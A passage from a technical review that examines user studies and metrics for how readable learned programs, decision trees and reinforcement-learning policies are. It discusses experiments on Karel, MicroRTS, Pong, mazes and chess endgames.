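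The choice of methods may partly explain this. Scalabrino and colleagues used only methods of 30 to 70 lines, to exclude trivial and very complex code, so the study doesn't show how a five-line program compares with a 500-line one. Their questions also depended on outside knowledge. In their example, four lines of code that call a web library are easy to read, but a developer who has never used the library won't know whether one of the calls can fail. A policy in a DSL poses the same problem whenever it uses a built-in action the reader doesn't know.

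### Cognitive complexity across ten studies

A year later, a meta-analysis reached a more encouraging conclusion. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, collected the data from ten experiments, including the one by Scalabrino and colleagues. Together these had about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets. None of the ten had set out to test cognitive complexity, so the researchers calculated it for each snippet and combined the correlations:

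| Outcome | Studies | Snippets | Combined correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer over code with higher cognitive complexity and rated it harder, but they made hardly any more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think readers may compensate for difficult code by spending more time on it. Lage's participants apparently did the same with decision sets.

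The combined measure in the last row is less informative than it looks. It multiplies time by the error rate relative to the best-answered snippet in the same study, so that snippet scores zero however long people spent on it.

A difference in analysis helps reconcile the negative result with the meta-analysis. Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether a metric predicts how well an individual developer understands a particular method. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged everyone's results for each snippet before calculating correlations, which removes most of the differences between people.

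Averaging results across readers can make a metric look much more accurate. Suppose differences between methods account for 10% of the variation in individual results, and the rest comes from chance and differences between readers. Even a perfect measure of a method's difficulty would then correlate with individual results at only 0.32. If nine people read each method and their results are averaged, the correlation rises to 0.71. A metric that predicts one reader's results poorly can therefore predict the average fairly well. The individual correlation is the relevant one for an engineer who has to sign off a policy, but someone choosing a house style for a team might care more about the average.

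The correlations in the meta-analysis don't control for code length. Longer code usually has more loops and conditions and also takes longer to read, so the 0.54 for time doesn't show that cognitive complexity predicts better than a line count. Most snippets were also simple. Only two of the studies had any snippet with a cognitive complexity above 15, the value at which SonarSource's tool starts to warn developers, so there is no evidence for that threshold.

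### Tracing code and saying what it does

Kasto and Whalley compared code metrics with the exam answers of 93 students on a first Java course. Some questions asked students to trace code and give its output, and others asked them to explain in plain English what it did. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated significantly with performance on the tracing questions, but no metric correlated significantly with performance on the explanation questions. The exam code was short, so the result may not extend to larger programs, but it fits the experiments with trees, where path length predicted the effort of tracing one case better than it predicted anything else.

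Understanding what a policy is for requires the kind of understanding that the explanation questions tested. Tracing doesn't require it. For example, a reader can answer every tracing question about the parity controller's tree correctly without noticing the rule.

Brain imaging might offer a measure that doesn't depend on the wording of questions. In 2018, Peitek and colleagues scanned 16 students while they worked out the output of Java snippets, using reduced activity in certain brain areas as a sign of concentration. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues' summary of the results, the students concentrated more on code with higher Halstead values and with a higher DepDegree, which counts the links between where a program sets a variable and where it uses that variable. Lines of code had the weakest relationship with concentration. Higher cyclomatic complexity went with less concentration,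 the opposite of what we would expect if it measured difficulty.

Peitek and colleagues warned against relying on these correlations because they had only 12 snippets and hadn't chosen them to compare metrics. For cognitive complexity, Muñoz Barón and colleagues found correlations between −0.20 and 0.20 in the same data, averaging zero. The DepDegree result is at least plausible, since a reader has to remember where each value came from. An ordinary decision tree sets no variables, so its reader doesn't have to keep track of them.

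### Shortening a program with a new relation

Naming a recurring piece of code can make a program shorter. In logic programming, where a program is a set of rules about relations, a learning system can do this by itself. This is called predicate invention, a predicate being any named relation, such as "X is a parent of Y". Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested whether predicate invention helps readers understand programs.

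One of their programs defines great-grandparents. Using only "father" and "mother", it needs eight rules, one for each possible line of descent. With a new relation, `p1`, it needs three. In simplified notation, with `p` as the relation being defined, they are:

```
p(A, D)    if  p1(A, B) and p1(B, C) and p1(C, D)
p1(A, B)   if  A is the father of B
p1(A, B)   if  A is the mother of B
```

Schmid and colleagues measured textual complexity by counting every appearance of a relation or variable. The table gives that count for their four programs. The last column shows how many participants could say what each program defined.

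| Program | Size without `p1` | Size with `p1` | Named correctly (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 |

The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. Each saw two of the programs with the new relation and two without. In half of the conditions, "father" and "mother" became `q1` and `q2`, so that readers couldn't rely on what they knew about families. Participants answered seven questions per program, such as whether the relation held between two particular people.

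Adding `p1` did not help in general. Shortening the program showed signs of a benefit only for great-grandparents, where the program became four times smaller. Participants scored about 1.6 points higher out of seven with the short version, but only if the family names were hidden and they didn't have to name the program before answering. The p-value for this difference was 0.09, and with so many combinations of conditions, one such result could easily be chance.

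Familiar names had somewhat clearer effects. They raised the score for grandfather by 1.55 points (p = 0.03) and for great-grandparent by 1.12 (p = 0.069). Students who could say what a program defined also answered more questions correctly. For ancestor, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. This doesn't prove that finding a name causes understanding, since a program is easier to name if you already understand it. Asking students to name the program first did not generally improve their answers.

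The ancestor program is small, but it refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. Fewer than half of the students recognized it, and it had the lowest scores. To understand it, a reader has to work out what repeating a rule leads to, while the longer great-grandparent program only requires noticing that its eight similar rules list the same pattern. However, students always saw ancestor last, so tiredness may have lowered its scores.

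Experience also mattered. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students who knew Prolog well, 13 answered everything correctly whichever version they saw. About a third of the students wrote notes on the question sheets, and some of these notes show students giving `p` and `p1` new names before answering. If readers supply the missing names themselves, a symbol count can't show whether they will find the program easy to understand.

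Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues later published this experiment together with a second one, in which people could not learn a relation from examples alone but applied it correctly after seeing the definition learned by a system called Metagol. So people can learn something from a machine-learned program that they would not have found by themselves.

### Learned rules that made players worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, showed people rules for winning a game. These rules are close to a policy, because they pick out a good move in each position. The game had the same structure as noughts and crosses but looked different. Players took turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers invented this version after three trials with ordinary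 noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, probably because many of the adults already played it well.

A system called MIPlain had learned separate rules for positions winnable in one, two or three of the player's own moves. Both groups of participants learned what a pair is, which is two thirds of a winning set with the last territory still free. In plain words, the rules were:

- To win in one move, complete a set.
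- To win in two, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that after your opponent's reply you have no pair but can apply the two-move rule.

Participants first chose moves in 15 positions. They then practised on nine more and learned which moves were right. One group also saw explanations of those moves in text and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, while the other group learned without them. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions, without explanations.

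The main analysis covers 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose starting scores were neither very high nor very low. People given explanations did better than the self-taught group on two-move wins (p = 0.028). The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. On three-move wins, people given explanations got worse (p = 0.005), although the two groups had started at the same level. A smaller student sample, with seven people in one group and two in the other, showed no significant effects.

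Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. The first concerns how many programs a learner would have to search through to find the right one. They calculate this number as

```
m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)
```

for a program with n rules, p relations to choose from, m rule templates and at most j conditions per rule. In the game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, which makes it 32^n. Four rules give about a million programs, and the seven rules needed to spell out the three-move strategy give about 34 billion. With the other numbers fixed, this measure ranks programs by their number of rules alone, although it makes the gap between four rules and seven look enormous.

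The second limit is on the work needed to apply a rule. Ai and colleagues measure this by adding up the symbols in everything a computer handles while it runs the rule on a position, which is similar to the operation counts that Slack and colleagues used. A rule should only help if running it takes less work than a solution that uses no more background concepts than necessary. The two-move rule meets this condition because the player can count pairs instead of looking further ahead. The one-move rule provides no such shortcut, which would explain why showing it made no difference.

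The harmful effect is a reason for caution, but the evidence for the cognitive window is weaker. The researchers estimated people's limit from participants' written descriptions of strategies in the same experiment, so it was not an independent prediction of where harm would begin. Online participants seldom described more than two rules' worth of the three-move strategy, and students seldom more than four. The researchers also tested only three strategies, and the longest required players to look furthest ahead, so the effects of length and look-ahead can't be separated. They treated the lack of a significant benefit from the one-move rule as confirmation, but a larger study might have found a small benefit.

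The result still counts against the rule of thumb that a definition should have at most seven plus or minus two rules. Ai and colleagues mention an early system for learning chess endgames that used this limit, which was taken from work on short-term memory. The full three-move strategy has seven rules, and learning from it made people play worse.

Named concepts did better in the island game than in the other experiments. Schmid and colleagues found no general benefit from the anonymous `p1`, and Lage's participants were faster when concepts had no names. In the island game, everyone had learned what a pair was before seeing any rules, so "two pairs" was already a familiar idea. This familiarity may explain the difference, but no experiment has compared familiar and newly taught names in otherwise identical programs.

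Ai and colleagues suggest teaching a complex strategy in small steps. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) develops this idea by comparing the orders in which people learn related concepts. It attributes the advantage of a good order to the learner needing fewer examples. If the order matters, a program of a given length can be easier or harder to understand depending on what readers learned first.

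The game measured how well people played after learning the rules, not how well they could predict MIPlain's moves. The players also had to remember the rules, whereas someone auditing a policy can usually look at them. The three-move rule might be harmless, or even helpful, if people could check each of its conditions against the board.

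## User studies of reinforcement-learning policies

Researchers can test whether people understand a learned policy by showing it to them and asking what the agent will do. Bashir and colleagues did this with programs that search algorithms had written for Karel the Robot and MicroRTS. They describe their study as the first systematic evaluation of how interpretable programmatic policies are, and say that earlier papers mostly printed a few programs and claimed they were interpretable.

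Participants came from the mailing lists of computing departments in two countries. In one department, 33 people evaluated Karel policies, and in the other, 60 people evaluated MicroRTS policies. On a scale of programming experience from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), the Karel group averaged 2.68 and the MicroRTS group 1.78, so results from the two languages can't be compared directly.

Participants read a tutorial about the game and its language, then answered review questions. For each policy, they rated how interpretable it was from 1 to 5 and chose the video that best matched its behaviour. The rating measures how well participants think they understand a policy, and the video question tests whether they do, although they could also find the right video by ruling out the others. Bashir and colleagues don't say how many videos each question offered, so the score expected from guessing is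 unknown.

### Five Karel policies

The shortest policy is for a task called StairClimber, in which the robot has to reach a marker on a staircase:

```
while noMarkersPresent:
    turnLeft
    move
    turnRight
    move
```

If the robot starts facing right, each pass through the loop takes it one cell up and one cell to the right. It stops when it is standing on the marker.

In Maze, the robot has to find a marker in a maze. In FourCorners, it has to put a marker in each corner of an empty grid, and in Seeder it has to put one in every cell. In TopOff, it has to add a marker on top of every marker in the bottom row. The table gives counts for the programs as printed. The node count includes actions, loops, branches, conditions and numbers of repetitions, but not sequencing.

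| Policy | Lines | Loops | Conditionals | Nodes | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 4.03 | 69% |
| FourCorners | 12 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Seeder | 13 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 2.53 | 66% |
| TopOff | 14 | 3 | 1 | 19 | 3.09 | 31% |

The averages fit 32 sets of answers, not 33, which would mean 24 people chose the right video for StairClimber and 10 for TopOff.

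Bashir and colleagues conclude that simple counts, such as the number of lines, loops or conditionals, can't capture interpretability. They had expected this because Scalabrino and colleagues had reported a negative result for source code. However, line count fits Bashir and colleagues' own Karel data fairly well. The two shortest policies did best on both measures, and a cut-off at ten lines would split the five policies into the same "more interpretable" and "less interpretable" groups that the researchers chose.

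Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. For the averages in the table, it is −0.70 between line count and rating, and −0.90 between line count and video score. Node count gives the same values because it puts the policies in the same order. With so few policies, random orderings would produce a correlation of at least 0.90 in either direction about 8% of the time, and one of at least 0.70 about 23% of the time.

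The data also can't show which count is best. The number of loops correlates more strongly with the rating (−0.82) than the line count does, but less strongly with the video score (−0.62). Bashir and colleagues propose an alternative score based on how well one LLM can reconstruct a policy from another LLM's description of it. In the same calculation, that score correlates at 0.90 with the rating and 0.70 with the video score, so these five policies give no clear reason to prefer it to counting lines.

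Their own table of counts seems to contain a good counterexample. It gives FourCorners and Seeder identical values, with 12 lines, two loops and two conditionals each, yet participants rated FourCorners significantly higher. But the Seeder program printed in the paper has 13 lines, five loops and no conditional, so the two policies aren't the same size after all. (With the published line counts, the correlations would be −0.67 for the rating and −0.97 for the video score.)

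Some policies also rank differently on the two questions. Seeder had the lowest rating, but 21 people found the right video for it, three more than for FourCorners. That difference isn't statistically significant, and a few participants said they could easily rule out some of the videos for Seeder. The TopOff result is more worrying, because its rating was about the same as those of FourCorners and Seeder, but its video score of 31% was significantly lower than that of every other policy. If there were four videos to choose from, guessing would score 25%. The ratings alone would not have shown that TopOff was so hard to predict.

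### Unused lines and an unwritten rule

Each of the five policies is for a different task, so the longer programs may have done worse for reasons other than length, and reading the programs suggests several.

Much of the Seeder policy has no useful effect. The version on the right below puts markers in the same cells:

```
Learned policy                    Shorter version

turnLeft                          turnLeft
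while noMarkersPresent:           while noMarkersPresent:
    putMarker                         putMarker
    repeat 10:                        repeat 10:
        move                              move
    repeat 5:                         while markersPresent:
        while markersPresent:             turnLeft
            turnLeft                      move
            move                          turnRight
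            turnRight
        pickMarker
while frontIsClear:
    turnLeft
```

The loop that starts with `while markersPresent` ends only when the robot reaches an empty cell. The program then runs `pickMarker` five times with nothing to pick up. The robot is still on an empty cell when the program checks the outer loop's condition, so that loop never ends and the last two lines never run. Removing the parts that have no effect reduces the program from 13 lines to 9 and from 18 nodes to 12. The only difference in behaviour is that the robot no longer makes five failed attempts to pick up a marker in each round, which might save some time.

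A search that optimizes only for return can leave useless lines in a program, and readers have to work through them to discover that they are useless. A good test of program size would be to show one group of people the learned policy and another group the shorter version, since the task and the pattern of markers would stay the same.

TopOff has even more lines that may not matter. While the robot walks to the right along the bottom row, there is a wall on its right and open space on its left. Under those conditions, neither of the program's two inner loops runs, and only five of its 14 lines have any effect:

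```
move
repeat 10:
    if markersPresent:
        putMarker
    move
```

These lines are easy to understand. The robot walks along the row and adds a marker wherever it finds one. But a reader of the full program has to use the layout of the grid to work out that the other nine lines don't apply. Those lines could apply if the robot turned, for example after walking into the wall at the end of the row.

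The FourCorners program has a different problem because, like the improved DoorKey program, it relies on the unwritten rule that a Karel robot turns around at a wall.

```
if leftIsClear:
    while leftIsClear:
        move
        if rightIsClear:
            turnLeft
            move
            turnLeft
            turnLeft
            move
            putMarker
        while frontIsClear:
            move
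```

Suppose the robot has just reached the bottom-right corner and is facing right. The loop starts again, and the following happens:

1. The robot tries to move, hits the wall and turns around, so it now faces left.
2. Its right side is now clear, so it turns left to face the bottom wall. It tries to move and turns around to face up.
3. Two left turns make it face down again. It tries to move once more and turns around to face up.
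4. It puts down a marker and walks up to the next corner.

None of the three `move` commands in the corner moves the robot to another cell. Without the rule about walls, the robot would get stuck in this corner facing right, with the bottom wall on its right-hand side, and would never place a marker. The paper's description of the language doesn't mention the rule, although participants may have learned it from the tutorial. Anyone who didn't know the rule would predict the wrong behaviour, however carefully they read the 12 lines.

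By contrast, Maze uses a strategy that many people already know: keeping one hand on the wall. The robot turns right whenever it can, and otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear. The strategy's familiarity could explain Maze's high rating just as well as its length does.

### Extra code in MicroRTS policies

In MicroRTS, two players command workers, buildings and combat units. Workers collect resources and put up buildings. Bases train more workers, and barracks train three kinds of combat unit, called Light, Heavy and Ranged. Bashir and colleagues chose two policies at random from a set learned through self-play. This is one of them, in simplified notation:

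```
for each unit:
    for each unit:
        harvest(2)
        idle
    train(Light, Up, 25)
    train(Worker, Right, 4)
    attack(Closest)
    for each unit:
        train(Heavy, Up, 3)
    for each unit:
        build(Barracks, Up, 1)
```

At every time step, the program tries to give each unit an action. The number in a command is an upper limit, so `harvest(2)` sends at most two workers to collect resources. Readers also need to know two rules that don't appear in the program. A command has no effect on a unit that can't carry it out, so telling a base to harvest is harmless. Once a unit has an action, later commands can't change it, so commands that run earlier have priority.

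The second rule could make much of this policy irrelevant. The `idle` command makes a unit stay where it is and attack only enemies that come within range. If it applies to every worker and combat unit without an action, no unit is left to carry out `attack` or `build`. Without barracks, the player can't train Light or Heavy units either. The player would then keep a few workers at home and wait, although the program appears to describe an army. A reader can't tell from the code whether `idle` works this way.

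To make the policies harder to read, Bashir and colleagues added code that doesn't affect behaviour. For example, some of it tells Ranged units to harvest, which only workers can do. According to the paper's text, this level of obfuscation adds 35 lines, but the printed versions have only 12 extra lines.

| Policy | Lines | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 11 | 3.90 | 56% |
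| Policy 1 with extra code | 23 | 3.40 | 49% |
| Policy 2 | 11 | 3.90 | 59% |
| Policy 2 with extra code | 23 | 3.19 | 40% |

For both policies, the extra code significantly lowered the rating, and fewer people chose the right video. Averaged over the two policies, the share of right answers fell from 57% to 44%. None of the differences in video scores was statistically significant, but a larger study might have found a clear difference, so the extra code may still have affected understanding.

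This part of the study avoids comparing policies across different tasks, because each policy appears with and without the extra lines. It is the paper's best evidence that readers find a longer version of the same policy less interpretable. But the added lines were useless, contained extra conditions and in some cases suggested things that couldn't happen. Twelve lines that did something sensible might have bothered readers less. To separate these effects, researchers could compare the obfuscated version with an equally long one in which every line matters, such as one with a loop written out as a list of steps.

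Line counts also aren't comparable across languages. The longer version of Policy 1 has almost twice as many lines as FourCorners but a higher rating (3.40 compared with 2.94). Different groups of participants rated the two, so the difference in ratings could reflect the readers as well as the languages.

### Obfuscated C programs

Bashir and colleagues note that programs with more lines tended to have lower ratings in both Karel and MicroRTS. But their argument against line counts depends on a third set of programs, written in C. They took three winning entries from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, where programmers compete to write the hardest code to understand, and compared them with ordinary programs for the same problems.

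| Problem | Lines, ordinary program | Lines, contest entry |
|---|---|---|
| List the proper subsets of a set | 18 | 9 |
| Estimate π | 11 | 6 |
| Sort the letters of a text | 16 | 4 |

Here the unreadable programs are shorter, so the correlation has the opposite sign. But no participants rated the C programs. Bashir and colleagues assigned the scores themselves, giving every ordinary program a 1 and every contest entry a 0. Those scores are plausible, since the contest's judges had already rewarded the entries for being unreadable.

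The line counts also depend on layout, because C allows programmers to put as much code as they like on one line. The paper prints the contest entry for subsets once as a single long line and once spread over about ten short ones. The entry for π contains a circle drawn with underscores and hyphens that takes up 16 rows, although the table lists the whole program as only six lines. A count of operators and operands would be less sensitive to layout, but the paper doesn't report one.

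The C programs are therefore good evidence that a low line count doesn't guarantee readability, especially if someone is trying to keep the code both short and obscure. They provide little evidence about whether line counts are useful for comparing policies that the same algorithm found in the same language, with one command per line. The five Karel policies are more relevant to that question, despite being so few.

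### A tree, a list and a network for cart-pole

Most user studies of policies compare different kinds of model, which also happen to differ in size. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) tested 15 people with three cart-pole policies.

Their training method starts with a "soft" tree. Each test uses a weighted sum of all the variables and gives a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, which lets the algorithm adjust the whole tree gradually. After training, they keep only the most heavily weighted variable in each test and the best action at each leaf, which leaves an ordinary decision tree. They used the same method to produce a decision list, an if/else-if chain.

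Each participant received the tree, the list and a small neural network. For each policy, they worked out which action it would take in five states, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. Participants rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and worked out the actions significantly faster with them.

Silva and colleagues had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier, which gave the network an advantage in the comparison. When participants saw the unsimplified network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. This is convincing evidence that people find multiplying and adding a long list of decimals more tedious than following a few tests.

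However, the paper doesn't report how many of the predicted actions were correct. A higher rating and a shorter time could reflect better understanding, but someone can also finish quickly by making mistakes. The researchers also didn't vary the size of the tree or the list, so the study can't show whether a tree with half as many nodes would have been easier.

Cart-pole was also a favourable task for the tree, because turning the soft tree into an ordinary one lowered its average return only from 500 to 499.5. On LunarLander, the same step lowered the return from 97.9 to −88. A user study on LunarLander would have needed to measure whether people would accept such a loss for a policy they can read, or to test them on a larger and more accurate tree.

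The learned trees and lists contain useless parts, as the Karel programs do. In the full cart-pole tree, two tests lead to the same action whatever their outcome. In the LunarLander list, many rules can never apply because earlier rules cover the same cases. Silva and colleagues removed redundant nodes from the versions they print in the main paper, much as the pruning paper merges neighbouring leaves with the same action.

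### Ratings of four Pong policies

In the INTERPRETER paper, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare policies for the Atari game Pong from four methods. The policies were a tree program from INTERPRETER, a set of polynomial equations from INSIGHT, a long list of rules from SCoBots, and a first-order logic policy from NUDGE.

Participants scored each policy from 0 to 10 on four qualities, including whether they could follow how it used each input and whether they could check that it chose the right action for the right reason. INTERPRETER had the highest scores, followed by NUDGE.

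The study asked participants for their opinions of the policies but did not test those opinions, for instance by having participants predict an action. Under the questionnaire's instructions, participants had to look at all four policies and understand the principle of each, but didn't have to read them carefully. Their scores are therefore first impressions. They may predict which format a practitioner would choose, but not whether the practitioner would notice an error in a policy written in that format.

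Size and format also changed together. INTERPRETER's Pong program, as printed in the paper, has six conditional tests. The INSIGHT policy calculates four quantities, each from a weighted sum of up to 24 position readings raised to the second or third power, and then combines them into a score for each action. Almost anyone would prefer the program, but the reason could be its shorter length, its use of "if" and "else", or its variable names, such as `Ball.y`. A fairer test of the format would compare a program with a set of equations of similar length.

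The result does bear on a prediction by Bashir and colleagues, who expected people with general programming experience to find oblique trees uninterpretable but thought experts might manage small and sparse ones. Practitioners' high scores for INTERPRETER's tree, whose oblique tests involve only two variables each, are consistent with that exception, but they don't show how people would cope with ten weighted variables in one test.

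Kohler and colleagues also show that someone who understands a policy can repair it, which is a more demanding test than rating it. One of the six tests in the Pong program uses the height of the opponent's paddle. This works in the normal game because the opponent follows the ball so closely that their heights are almost perfectly correlated. In a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, policies that rely on the opponent's position tend to fail. The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`, and the edited program played as well as before in the normal game and did not lose performance in the modified one.

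They also repaired a 32-node program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine should rescue divers. The policy had learned to shoot enemies instead, because only that earned points. They added a rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine up whenever it has a diver on board. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

These edits are good evidence that a readable policy can be useful, but they required different amounts of reading. For the Pong edit, someone had to find the faulty test and know why it was faulty. The Seaquest edit overrides the rest of the program, so it would have worked just as well when added to a program with 3,200 nodes. The researchers made both edits themselves, and they knew the games and already knew from earlier work what was wrong. A more informative study would give the programs to practitioners who hadn't heard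 about these faults and count how many found them.

### Tracing a tree of learned features

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, designed a user study with a prediction task and a trust task. In the prediction task, participants receive a state from an Atari game and a simplified policy, and work out by hand which action the agent would take. In the trust task, they watch pairs of clips, one showing the original neural policy and the other the simplified policy, and rate their trust in each agent's decisions on a five-point scale.

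Qian and Zhao report that their approach improves people's understanding of the agent. The conclusions that the prediction task can support depend on the simplified policy's inputs, which, like those of the Atari trees in *ReShap*, are 16 features extracted by a neural network. The method calculates how much each feature contributed to the agent's choices, groups states with similar contributions, and finds points on the boundary between each pair of groups. It then computes the original policy's action at those points and fits a decision tree to the results.

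In MsPacman, the agent has nine actions, so there are nine groups and 36 pairs, with one boundary point for each pair. A tree fitted to these 36 points can't have more than 36 leaves if each leaf has to contain at least one point. The tree is therefore small partly because it was fitted to so few points, and its size doesn't necessarily mean that the agent follows a simple strategy.

The paper traces one path through a tree for MsPacman:

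| Test | Value in this state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 12 ≤ 14,173.283 | 8,493.874 | Yes |
| Feature 4 ≤ 2,304.729 | 530.9578 | Yes |
| Feature 2 ≤ 6,694.608 | 5,753.206 | Yes, so take action 7 |

Making three comparisons is easy, and a careful participant could answer every question of this kind correctly without knowing whether feature 12 relates to a ghost, a pellet or a wall.

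## Short policies that stay opaque and long ones that stay readable

The three comparisons in the MsPacman tree are easy because a neural network has already turned the screen into numbers such as feature 12. The node count leaves out that work. Taken to the extreme, any neural policy that chooses between two actions can become a tree of three nodes:

```
if network(screen) > 0:  left
else:                    right
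```

A depth-1 tree that splits on the network's output can copy the network perfectly, but reading it doesn't explain why the agent chooses an action. A tree over 16 learned features has the same problem to a lesser degree, because part of the decision still happens in the network that computes those features. The node count doesn't show how much of the decision happens in the network and how much in the tree.

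The Atari programs that Kohler and colleagues distil also depend on a preprocessing step that reads the positions of the game's objects from memory. But if a program tests the height of the ball, a reader can check that height against the screen, which isn't possible for a claim such as "feature 12 is 8,493.874". Nobody seems to have tested readers on two versions of a policy that differ only in whether the inputs can be checked this way. The closest evidence is Piltaver's survey, in which respondents preferred a tree with meaningful names to the same tree with meaningless ones.

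### Shallow trees for mazes

A test can also involve computation that tree depth doesn't count, even when its inputs are clear. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) studies an agent that has to reach a goal in a d-dimensional space with k box-shaped obstacles. It proves that every such maze has an optimal policy that is a decision tree of depth O(log k + 2^d), where each test compares a linear function of the agent's position with a threshold. The paper defines a policy's complexity as its depth and concludes that in mazes with few dimensions a policy can be both interpretable and optimal.

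In two dimensions, the construction works like this:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and add a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles.
2. Find the agent's rectangle with two binary searches, one on its horizontal position and one on its vertical position.
3. For each corner of the rectangle, add the agent's distance to the corner and the length of the shortest path from there to the goal. Go to the corner with the smallest total.
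4. Continue from corner to corner until the agent reaches the goal.

In Mansour and colleagues' example maze, the goal is at (0, 0) and the agent starts at (2, −2). The totals for the four corners are 4, 6, 6 and 8, so the agent heads for the corner with the lowest total, at (1, −1).

With 100 obstacles, there can be 201 lines in each direction and therefore 202 × 202 = 40,804 rectangles. The two binary searches take at most 8 tests each and comparing four corners takes 3, so the agent finds its next corner after at most 19 tests. A tree with a separate branch for every rectangle is therefore shallow, but it has more than 80,000 nodes.

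A decision in this tree would be easy to trace but harder to explain, because the thresholds summarize calculations that the tree doesn't contain. Suppose a wall runs from x = 0 to x = 10, with the robot below it at position x and the goal above it. The goal is 7 steps from the wall's left end and 13 from its right end. The left route is shorter if x + 7 < (10 − x) + 13, which simplifies to x < 8. A reader can apply the test "x < 8" in a second, but checking that 8 is correct means working out both routes again.

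The four-step description above is far shorter than the tree and gives the reason for every test. With it, a reader can understand the tree's 40,804 branches without looking at them, although an auditor would still have to trust or check the table of shortest distances. Recovering the description from the tree alone would be hard. These points follow from the construction, since the theorem limits the tree's depth and doesn't address how well people can read it.

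A weighted sum can also replace several ordinary tests. The braking rule "2 × near + fast + wet ≥ 3" from earlier needs one test and two leaves, while the equivalent tree has 7 nodes. The shorter version takes more arithmetic, and a reader has to try combinations to discover that the vehicle brakes only when an obstacle is near.

### Langton's ant

Some short policies have clear tests and simple actions but produce behaviour that readers can't predict. A famous example is Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton described in 1986. The ant moves on a grid of white and black cells. On a white cell it turns right, on a black cell it turns left, and in both cases it changes the cell's colour and steps forward. If a marker stands for black, the rule can be written in the Karel language:

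```
while frontIsClear:
    if noMarkersPresent:
        turnRight
        putMarker
    else:
        turnLeft
        pickMarker
    move
```

This program has 9 nodes, one fewer than the Maze policy in the study by Bashir and colleagues. Without the loop and the actions that both branches share, only one test with two outcomes remains.

The robot's behavior on an empty grid with no walls is not apparent from its program. The first four steps take it around a square of four cells and back to its starting point. That cell now has a marker, so on the fifth step the robot turns left instead of right. It makes a few symmetrical patterns and then wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps. After that it settles into a 104-step cycle that moves it two cells diagonally, which it repeats forever.

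A reader can easily work out the robot's next action and can check the whole program in under a minute, but they have to simulate the program to say where the robot will be after 5,000 steps. The people who discovered the long cycle found it by running the rule, so no user study is needed to show that simulation is necessary.

The marker-laying robot from earlier also changes its grid, and its program is only 5 nodes shorter than the ant's. But the robot never returns to a cell it has marked, so its markers can't affect its later actions. The ant keeps returning to cells it has changed, which makes the grid a growing memory. A node count doesn't distinguish a policy that reads its own marks from one that only leaves them.

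The ant can never stay within a limited area, a fact that is easier to prove than to observe. If it did, the ant and the grid would eventually return to an earlier arrangement, and the path would repeat forever. Consider the rightmost cell in the top row of that repeating path. The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical, and it always enters a given cell in the same one of these two ways. It can only use this cell's left and bottom sides, so it must make the same turn there on every visit. But the cell changes colour each time, which makes the ant turn the other way on the next visit, a contradiction. A person could follow this argument and still be unable to predict the next 20 steps in their head, so it is possible to understand a policy without being able to simulate it, and the reverse is also possible.

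### Chess trees that experts could not follow

The best-known examples of accurate but unreadable decision trees come from chess. J. R. Quinlan's program ID3 learns a tree from examples. It builds a tree from a small sample, checks it against the remaining examples, adds some of the ones the tree got wrong to the sample, and repeats until the tree makes no mistakes. If the examples include every legal position in an endgame, the finished tree is correct for every position in that endgame.

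Michie (1982) describes tests of ID3 on endgames with a king and rook against a king and knight. Chess masters can easily recognize the patterns in these endgames, but programming them by hand was practically impossible. Michie later described an ID3 tree for a chess endgame that was fast and completely correct but that chess experts found incomprehensible. This is an anecdote, so it can't show how large a tree has to be before experts give up, or whether they could trace a single position through this one.

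*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) gives a more detailed comparison. In its harder problem, White has a king and a pawn one square from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. The tree classifies positions by whether White, who moves next, can force a win. It doesn't choose moves, but a player could use its classifications to decide which positions to aim for. White can force a win in 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions.

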